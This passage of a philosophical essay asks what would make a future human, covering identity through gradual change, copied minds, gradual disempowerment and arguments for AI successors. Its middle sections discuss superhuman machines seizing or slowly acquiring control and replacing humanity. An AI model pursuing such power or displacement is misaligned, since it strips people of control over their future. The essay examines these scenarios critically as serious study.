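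Vinge also worried about minds that can divide or merge, which would turn the single line of successors into a network. Suppose two minds that share 60 of their 100 traits merge, and the new mind takes 20 of its other 40 traits from each. It shares 80 traits with each predecessor, so each has lost 20 in one step. If a mind divides into two exact copies that develop separately, both pass the neighbour test at first but may soon stop recognising each other. Someone using the anchored test on a merged mind must also decide which predecessor supplies the anchor.

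Chislenko was less attached to a lasting self. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he wrote that changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even when the change is an improvement, and he called this "death forward". His advice was to give up the idea of a static identity and "think of yourself as a process". This may make change less frightening, but it doesn't help anyone decide which changes to accept. A process can continue in almost any direction, as when a town fire becomes a forest fire, so anyone who prefers one continuation to another still has to say what should last.

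Bostrom is more specific about what should last. In his essay on becoming posthuman, he argues that a transformation is more likely to preserve identity if it adds abilities without sacrificing old ones and happens gradually, in steps the person freely and competently chooses. The person should also keep their memories, many of their basic desires and many of their relationships, and the change should fit the story they tell about their life. These conditions rule out the pill. But "many" is vague, and a person who keeps many of their desires at each step may have none of the original ones by the end. The conditions therefore protect someone through a long series of steps only if they apply to the whole series.

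In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir raises a problem that remains even if the change is gradual. People who hope to become posthuman usually want to enjoy that life themselves. Weir argues that this reason makes sense only if personal identity is a deep fact beyond physical and psychological connections, as most people assume. But he thinks that believing technology could turn a person into a nonbiological posthuman depends on the opposite view, that identity consists only of those connections. A supporter could follow Parfit and reply that it is enough to care about the connections themselves. That reply gives people a reason to want successors who resemble them, even if those successors are not the same people.

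### Why improvement looks like survival

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway worker. By the usual account he became much crueller, and friends said he was "no longer Gage". Historians dispute parts of the story, but philosophers have often used it to argue that a big enough change in personality seems to end a person's identity. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia suspected that the direction of the change mattered too.

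Tobia gave 140 people one of two versions of the story. In one, a kind man became cruel after the accident, and in the other, a cruel man became kind. They then answered on a scale from 1 (he was still the same person) to 7 (the original man no longer existed). Tobia also adapted Parfit's story about a young Russian heir who plans to give his land to the peasants and makes his wife promise to hold him to it, even if he later changes his mind. In the reversed version, the heir wants to keep the land when he is young and give it away when he is older.

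Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* reports a later experiment about a patient whose character changed after brain surgery. The patient then asked researchers to destroy data they had collected about him before the operation.

| Story | Average rating after improvement | Average rating after deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Railway worker | 2.61 | 3.26 |
| Russian heir | 2.85 | 3.63 |
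| Brain-surgery patient | 2.77 | 3.80 |

In all three stories, people were more inclined to say the person had survived when he had changed for the better. The effect is modest, and every average is below the midpoint of 4, so even the groups who read about a decline leaned towards "same person". Two of the questions asked about more than identity. Participants who thought the patient was the same man had to agree that he could destroy the data, so some may have been answering a question about his rights.

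*One—But Not the Same* raises a more basic difficulty. Philosophers usually ask about numerical identity, which is whether two descriptions refer to one individual, but it is hard to put this question to people who don't know the term. When people say "he's not the same person", they often mean only that someone's character has changed. Even if that is all they mean, Tobia's results show that the direction of the change affects how readily they say it.

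Tobia finds the same pattern in Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*. Surgery makes Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, exceptionally intelligent, and then the effect wears off. Charlie at the end closely resembles Charlie at the beginning, so the two changes are about equally large. Yet some readers regard the intelligent Charlie as his real self and the decline as a kind of death.

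If people respond similarly to a long series of changes, they will be more inclined to say that humanity survived if they see the changes as progress than if they see them as decline. People may then seem to disagree about whether humanity survived when they really disagree about what is valuable. Later generations will probably regard many of their own traits as improvements, which would make them see continuity when they look back. Tobia's participants judged one man after one sudden change, so applying the result to a long series is a guess.

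Jennifer Rowe, commenting in the *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, asked whether people would be more willing to call Gage the same man if he consciously embraced his new character. If so, a process that changes people and makes them approve of the change could mislead observers as well as the people themselves.

### A combined procedure

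The neighbour test is good at detecting sudden changes, and the anchored test is good at detecting slow ones. A workable procedure could use both and allow time to reconsider.

1. **Compare neighbours.** Before each step, the people who will take it and some who will not write down what they expect to lose. If the list is long, they divide the step into smaller ones or try it first in a form they can reverse.
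2. **Keep a short fixed list.** Every stage must retain a few abilities that the first stage chose. For example, its members must be able to refuse the next step, care about the suffering of others and explain fairly why their predecessors valued what they did.
3. **Pause and review.** After every five steps, say, the series stops. Reviewers compare the current stage with the fixed list and with the earlier predictions of loss. They include people who did not take the recent steps, and they have the power to end the series.

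The list should be short because a long one would repeat the magistrate's mistake. We can test a proposed item by asking whether it would have blocked past changes that we now endorse. Requiring deference to rank would have blocked many of them, while requiring the ability to refuse would have blocked very few. This test relies on our own view of history, so it cannot reveal an error that we still share with the people of 1676.

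In the example with 100 traits, suppose the list protects 20 and each step replaces five of the others. Neighbours in the series still share 95 traits. After 14 steps, about 52 of the original traits remain, only slightly more than the 49 that would remain without protection. Protection makes more difference later. After 90 steps, all 20 protected traits remain, but almost none of the other 80 do. Whoever writes the list in the first stage has to decide whether those 20 are enough to make someone recognisably human.

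If several groups are changing at once, a group that pauses for review may fall behind one that doesn't, and Lorrey expected people who fell too far behind to become obsolete. The procedure therefore needs either agreement among the groups or some way to protect those that wait.

Even if people agree on the list, later generations have to interpret it. The United States has prohibited "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same words since 1791, when American courts still sentenced people to whipping. Most Americans today would probably call whipping cruel and say that they understand the word better than the people who adopted it. The fiftieth generation could likewise claim to understand "refuse" or "suffering" better than we do, while allowing things that would horrify us. Reviewers who had not changed could object, but only while they still understood what the fiftieth generation was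 doing.

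## Judging a whole future and the relations within it

The fiftieth generation may share its world with people who refused every change, with copied minds and with machines. Whether that world is a human future is a different question from whether each being in it is human. If eight billion ordinary people ran their own affairs with the help of a few superhuman machines, the future could be human even though its most capable members were not. But if machines kept the same eight billion people in comfortable reserves and made every important decision, few people today would call that humanity's future, even though everyone in the reserves would be human by any standard for a single being.

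The answer also depends on what one measures. Suppose ten billion ordinary people share a world with 100 million copied minds, each running a thousand times faster. The copies make up about 1% of the population. But they live through 100 billion years of experience in each calendar year, against ten billion for everyone else, so they have about 91% of all experience. If they vote every four years, each copy experiences 4,000 years between elections. Anyone judging whether this future is human should say whether they are going by population, experience or influence.

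### Four futures

In one possible future, people enhance themselves step by step. Enhanced people live alongside those who refused, and make most of the decisions. Parents and children can always talk to each other, but people who refused may depend on intermediaries. In the IEET essay *Proteus, meet Leviathan*, the philosopher Russell Blackford argues against letting too large a capability gap open between the enhanced and the unenhanced. He also thinks we should avoid creating intelligent beings who lack our range of expressions. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) warns that people who enhance themselves aggressively may become too different from everyone else to sympathise with them, and sympathy helps stop people from harming one another.

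Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes another future, in which copied human minds run very fast. He expects most copies to come from a few hundred highly productive people, because employers can copy the best workers as often as they like. If 100 million copies came from 500 people, each person would have 200,000 copies on average. Even if every copy counted as human, this future might contain less human variety than a small town. Ordinary people would live on their investments, as long as the copies respected their property.

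Unenhanced people might instead live beside superhuman machines, each side keeping to its own affairs. Or the machines might be alone. They could read everything we had written, but nobody could correct them if they misunderstood it.

| Future | Who exists | Who decides | Contact that remains | Standards it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People enhanced by steps | Enhanced people and some who refused | Mostly the enhanced | Direct between generations; otherwise through intermediaries | Lineage, unless the population splits; neighbour test; anchored test only if enough original traits last |
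| Copied minds running fast | Copies of a few people, and ordinary people | The copies, or whoever owns their computers | Direct but slow | Communication and probably self-description; the copies fail the lineage standard |
| People beside separate machines | Ordinary people and superhuman machines | People in their own areas, machines elsewhere | Perhaps very little | The people pass every standard; the future is human only if they keep real control |
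| Machines alone | Machines | Machines | Records only | Self-description at most, if the machines consider themselves human |

### Sharing the world with machines

Michael Nielsen argued in 1998 that superhuman machines need not take over. He defined a "Dominant AI" as one that seizes control of every area in which people care about being in charge, and he thought it far from certain that a superintelligent machine would do this. It might not want to, just as the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. It might also want resources that people don't use. Nielsen compared this to humans and bacteria, which both have a claim to be the dominant species on Earth, though neither has had to displace the other. In the areas the machines left alone, human life could go on much as before.

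Vinge added that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he worried that second- and third-rate superhumans would still be stuck in our territory.

Other large animals may have more in common with people than bacteria do, and they have done much worse than bacteria. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that wild mammals make up about 4% of the total mass of mammals, while livestock account for 60% and humans for 36%. Farmers displaced wild animals because they needed the same land, whether or not they wanted power over the animals. Machines that use electricity, metals and cooling water would need some of the same resources we do, so to coexist with us they would have to either go elsewhere or agree with us on who gets what.

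Even people who keep their land can lose control over what happens on it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might happen without any machine seizing power or even seeking it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas. If machines do all this more cheaply, that need disappears. A firm that replaces its staff may only be keeping up with its competitors, and a government that lives on taxes from the firm's machines has less reason to care what the former staff think. Each change can also encourage others, for example when firms that employ few people spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit machines.

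Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. Governments funded by oil can often ignore their citizens more easily than governments that depend on income tax. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so established institutions can survive such a change. Voting rights and share ownership might likewise outlast the need for human labour. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these protections would be enough, because the pressure would affect every institution at once. Nobody has observed an economy that can do without people, so it is hard to know how strong the pressure would be.

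People would have more bargaining power if the machines still needed them. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford suggested in 1998 that superhumans would have to protect their physical necessities against an envious majority. Vinge replied that the superhumans would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

The tests for single beings would not detect gradual disempowerment, because the people would be as human as ever. A more useful test is whether they could still stop a project that nearly all of them opposed. If they could not, somebody else would control the future, even though the people were alive and comfortable.

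### The case for successors

Some writers would accept a future without humans if the right machines took our place. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives the most careful argument for this:

1. If a modest sacrifice on our part would make life much better for those who come after us, we should make it, even when different beings will exist as a result.
2. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, but without our illnesses, cruelty and self-defeating desires.
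3. Human lives are far from the best possible, and the resources that sustain them could sustain better artificial lives.
4. Once we can make such beings, we should therefore arrange our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller supports the first step by comparing it with the more familiar principle that we should not enrich ourselves by making future lives much worse. People who accept this principle usually think it is wrong to cause severe global warming, even though a different policy would lead to different people being born. He sees no good reason to accept a duty not to lower future well-being but deny any duty to raise it.

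He also requires that the replacement involve neither force nor suicide, and that people who want children be allowed to have them. Humanity could dwindle over many generations, and its last members would have artificial companions. He claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, and leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

In the gradual version, if every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would fall below 1,000 after 23 generations, or about 575 years. Each generation would have to agree, and any of them could change its mind.

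Shiller answers three objections. If some imperfections make life better, we can give them to our successors in the right amounts, which evolution is unlikely to have given us. Even if medicine could perfect human beings, creating successors from scratch would probably still be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for repair. And if human existence adds to the world's diversity, a few small human communities would preserve that value. This last reply changes the conclusion substantially, because humanity would not be extinct if those communities survived.

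The argument is weakest where it assumes that we would lose little. Much of what people do makes sense to them only because they expect others to live after them. For example, a scientist may work on a disease that she has no hope of curing herself. If people would find their lives much less meaningful knowing that humanity was about to end, even a painless replacement would be a serious loss to them. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, suggests that artificial offspring could meet this need by providing a "collective afterlife", a series of human-like lives that continues after our own. But this requires successors who share enough of our concerns to continue our projects, whereas Shiller's reasons would also favour successors who were happy in ways that meant nothing to us.

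Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks control will pass to digital intelligences or augmented humans whether or not we approve. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that humanity has no unified government to prevent this, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said we could regard these successors as our offspring and be proud of them, or as something other than us and be horrified, and he thought the choice was largely ours.

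Nielsen's remark about Feynman applies to Sutton's last premise, since intelligent people often don't seek power, or seek it and fail. But Sutton's argument requires only that some of the machines seek power and get it. More seriously, predicting an outcome doesn't establish whether we should welcome it, just as people can be certain that they will die and still want to postpone it.

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, wants a standard for deciding when humanity should hand over control. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, instead of humanity, govern and determine the future of life. He held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025. He emphasises consciousness and a continuing power to grow and create new kinds of value. This standard is stricter than welcoming any intelligence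 that takes control, but both qualities are hard to check. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, so we might wrongly judge a machine to be conscious and hand the future to something that experiences nothing.

The philosopher and historian Émile Torres distinguishes several kinds of extinction in the book *Human Extinction* (2023), and these help to separate the proposals:

- **Demographic extinction** happens when the number of human beings falls to zero.
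- **Phyletic extinction** happens when our species evolves into another one.
- **Terminal extinction** means that our species disappears and never returns.
- **Final extinction** means that it disappears for good and leaves no successors.
- **Normative extinction** happens when we have successors but they lack something essential, such as consciousness.
- **Premature extinction** happens before humanity has achieved some important goal.

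Gradual enhancement could turn humanity into a different species, which would be phyletic extinction, without anyone dying early. Shiller's full proposal would be terminal extinction but not final extinction, because humans would disappear permanently but leave successors. If Faggella's successor turned out not to be conscious, the extinction would also be normative, meaning that what replaced us would lack something we consider very important. Many people would think this no better than final extinction.

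Torres has also pointed out that some writers use "humanity" to include our posthuman descendants, which lets them say they oppose human extinction while accepting the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. This ambiguity may partly explain an exchange from June 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes, then talked about transforming human beings. Someone who hopes that people will change radically may be unsure whether the human race would still "endure" after such a change.

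### Loyalty to humans

Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of our own sex or race. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejects that comparison in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death in 2003. He starts from the idea that things are important to somebody rather than to the universe, and human beings are important to us. He argues that "It's a human being" is already a reason to help. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first finding out how intelligent or self-aware they are.

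Critics reply that "he's white" would then be just as good a reason. Williams answers that racists who had to justify themselves usually went further and falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. People who favour humans don't usually support their preference with similar claims, and he thinks such claims wouldn't help. Suppose someone says that humans matter more because they have language and culture. Insects have remarkable abilities too, and we could call ours better in themselves only from a cosmic point of view, which does not exist. The same difficulty affects philosophers who replace "human" with "person", because they value self-awareness and rationality largely for being central to human life.

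Williams tests his view by imagining benevolent, reasonable aliens who are better than us at running peaceful societies. Experience has taught them that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they propose to remove some of our peculiarities painlessly. Some people would collaborate, while others would organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, which is an ethical idea we already have. If the aliens decided that the universe would be better without us, he doubts that anyone who had rejected this loyalty could be sure that refusing was not just another prejudice, and he thinks the only question left would be which side we were on.

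The aliens resemble Faggella's worthy successor, and Williams's argument shows that someone could admit their superiority and still refuse to hand over the future to them. The argument doesn't justify conquest or contempt. Williams thought our sympathies give us good reasons to care about animals, and he allowed that the best arrangement with very different aliens might be a non-aggression pact at a distance.

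Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist who argues that we have duties to radically enhanced beings, has criticised Williams's essay in detail. Grau (2016) answers him in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Savulescu says that racists could have treated race as a reason in itself, as Williams treats humanity, so the difference between racism and favouring humans is only an accident of history. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that he admitted favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference. Savulescu also denies that his side needs a cosmic point of view, because it can appeal to the badness of suffering and to properties that people value. Grau doesn't object to people who simply value rationality more than humanity, but he thinks their values have no firmer foundation than Williams's.

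This defence leaves open a question raised in a set of university course notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*. If favouring humans is a form of group loyalty, which group loyalties are acceptable? Loyalty to family and loyalty to race both come naturally to many people, but usually only the first is acceptable. One difference is what people use them to excuse. Parents may spend their wages on their own children, but they may not take a neighbour's kidney for them. By that standard, loyalty to humans could justify keeping a share of the future for ourselves, but not cruelty to successors who can suffer.

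Williams's argument also doesn't settle who belongs to the group. He means members of our species, so the enhanced descendant qualifies until her population becomes a separate species. After that, loyalty to the group would require her great-grandparents to take sides against her, which seems absurd. Most people would probably stay loyal to their family even if it included another species.

### Whether more capable beings would count for more

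Moral status concerns what everyone owes a being, whereas loyalty concerns what we may do for our own side. The philosopher Allen Buchanan says that a being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right, and that it has higher moral status than another being if it counts for more. He doubts that anything could have a higher status than a person, meaning a being that can reason about what to do and hold others accountable. On his view, personhood is a threshold, and everyone above it has equal status because someone who reasons brilliantly is no more a person than someone who reasons adequately. An enhanced person might therefore be admirable, but would not be entitled to more than other people.

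*Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (Agar 2012) argues that there may be further thresholds of moral status above the one people have crossed. It uses Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes a being's status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference, but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it puts students of somewhat different ability in the same intermediate class and moves up only those who are much better. All living people could be equal because they fall between two weak thresholds, and then we could infer nothing from their equality about the status of beings far beyond the human range.

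Buchanan asks why, if a higher status is possible, nobody can describe what would qualify someone for it. Agar answers that we should expect this, because if the qualification is a way of thinking, anyone who fully understood it could do at least some of that thinking and so would already qualify. He suggests that we defer to sincere beings who are cleverer than us, much as he believes that 0.999… equals 1 because better mathematicians say so. But unlike those mathematicians, beings who say they deserve more than us would gain from being believed. Students can also check many of the mathematicians' other results. We would need similar evidence before trusting superhuman beings' judgement about status, and even good results in mathematics would not show that they were judging fairly.

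A second puzzle is how anyone could have stronger rights than a person, if persons are already inviolable. Jeff McMahan replies that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people accept that it could be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a whole town. Suppose, for illustration, that sacrificing one person is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 others. Sacrificing a being of higher status might be permissible only if it saves at least 10,000 people.

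Making superior beings harder to sacrifice than us would not by itself reduce our protection, since it would still be wrong to sacrifice one of us to save 999 people. But if saving one superior being also counted for as much as saving ten people, sacrificing one of us to save only 100 superior beings would become permissible. People who discuss graded status should therefore say whether they mean that superior beings are harder to sacrifice, more important to save, or both.

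The views also differ on who should get scarce medicine. Suppose there is one dose, and an ordinary person and a far more capable being will both die without it. On Buchanan's view, they have an equal claim to it and could toss a coin. If greater capacities give a being a stronger claim to be saved, the more capable being gets the dose.

David DeGrazia, another philosopher, suggests dropping levels of status and considering only what each being stands to lose. He starts with four people and a dog on a sinking lifeboat. Most people would throw the dog overboard, but perhaps only because it would lose less by dying, not because its status is lower. This approach sounds more equal but may not help us, because if the capable being would live another thousand years and the person another forty, the being has far more to lose and still gets the dose.

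DeGrazia also imagines people in 2145 who speak a dozen languages, see through their own biases and almost never act against their better judgement. He thinks they would be about as justified in ranking themselves above us as we are in ranking ourselves above animals. Buchanan replies that we can give and respond to reasons, as they can, while even the cleverest dogs cannot. His threshold therefore gives us a defence that dogs lack, as long as the superior beings accept that accountability is what matters.

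Even with equal status, ordinary people could lose political power. Societies run on rules that children and some cognitively disabled adults can't follow, and most people think this is permissible. Douglas suggests that superenhanced beings might similarly be entitled to exclude us from politics by introducing institutions too complicated for us. But those who govern for children are supposed to act in their interests, and most children grow up to take part in politics. If the comparison is fair, superior beings would owe us guardians who could be dismissed for neglect, and a way to take part if we became able to.

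Agar concludes that we should not risk creating beings whose needs would take precedence over ours, because nobody is owed existence and beings we never create have no needs to meet. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that such beings are possible but rejects Agar's conclusion. Douglas argues that a harm does not make an action wrong if enough good accompanies it, and superior beings might cure diseases that we could not. This reply assumes that the benefits would reach ordinary people, who would bear the risk.

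### Our treatment of animals as a precedent

People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year. Robert Nozick argued that if we claim the right to eat animals because we are cleverer than they are, visitors who were cleverer than us by the same amount could claim the right to eat us. Williams pointed out that someone who eats meat may be relying on how little the animals understand, rather than on how far they are below us. If so, the visitors could not use the same reason to eat us, because their arrival would not change how much we understand.

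Whether our treatment of animals sets a precedent for how superior beings may treat us depends on how people justify it. If they appeal to the size of the gap between us and animals, they endorse a rule that superior beings could apply to us. If they instead appeal to animals' inability to reason, they do not, because humans can reason. But if the ability to suffer is what matters, as many opponents of factory farming believe, then our treatment of animals is mostly wrong and superior beings should not copy it.

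A precedent may be influential even if nobody can defend it. Machines that learned about ethics from human writing would have been trained on many defences of using weaker creatures, as well as many criticisms. Treating animals better might therefore set a better example for our successors, but it would not guarantee that they followed it.

Moral status is also distinct from treatment, since beings with the same status may need to be treated differently. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) gives the example of mice engineered so that compassion requires treating them differently from other mice. Their status is unchanged because both kinds are owed compassion. But status would change if technology gave chimpanzees an adult human's capacity for autonomy and practical reasoning. If those capacities are the basis of "human" rights, the chimpanzees would then have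 those rights.

### What the word "human" adds

We can test whether being human matters morally by changing whether someone is human while keeping everything else as similar as possible. The example of the enhanced chimpanzees shows that being human is probably not necessary for full rights. This idea isn't especially modern, since people have long imagined angels, elves and aliens as their moral equals.

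Being human may still be enough to earn protection. Most people would think it far worse to kill a newborn baby without any family than a pig that is at least as aware of its surroundings. Yet both are sentient, neither is a person in Buchanan's sense, and neither has a close relationship with anybody. The philosopher Peter Singer, who thinks we should judge a being by its actual characteristics, has to treat part of this reaction as a mistake. Williams can explain it directly, because the baby is one of us. Many people would feel the same about a baby who was certain to die within a week, so the reaction doesn't seem to depend only on the baby's potential to become a person.

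The choice is harder when the two people in a fire are both strangers, one a human being and the other Oderberg's three-headed alien, Glog. Both are persons and both can suffer. Someone who would toss a coin thinks being human is no reason to save one over the other, while someone who would save the human first treats species as a reason in itself, or as a very wide kind of relationship. People could reasonably disagree about this without either side denying Glog any rights. Grau's view allows for favouring the human, since he says that being human can matter morally without preventing some nonhuman from having equal or even higher status.

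But if we may favour our own kind, so may Glog's people and superhuman machines. If they faced the same fire, Williams's argument would permit them to save one another first. They would be stronger and would probably control more of the rescue equipment, so we would lose more from the principle than they would.

This gives practical importance to a question that David Brin, a scientist and novelist, asked in the 1998 discussion: if artificial beings are to replace us, can we design them to think of themselves as human? A machine that only says it is human may just be repeating its training. One that sincerely counted itself among us might extend its loyalty to ordinary people too. But it could claim a human's share of votes and resources, and its copies could soon outnumber everyone else. These successors would care about humanity, but they could outvote the rest of us on what was good for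 it.
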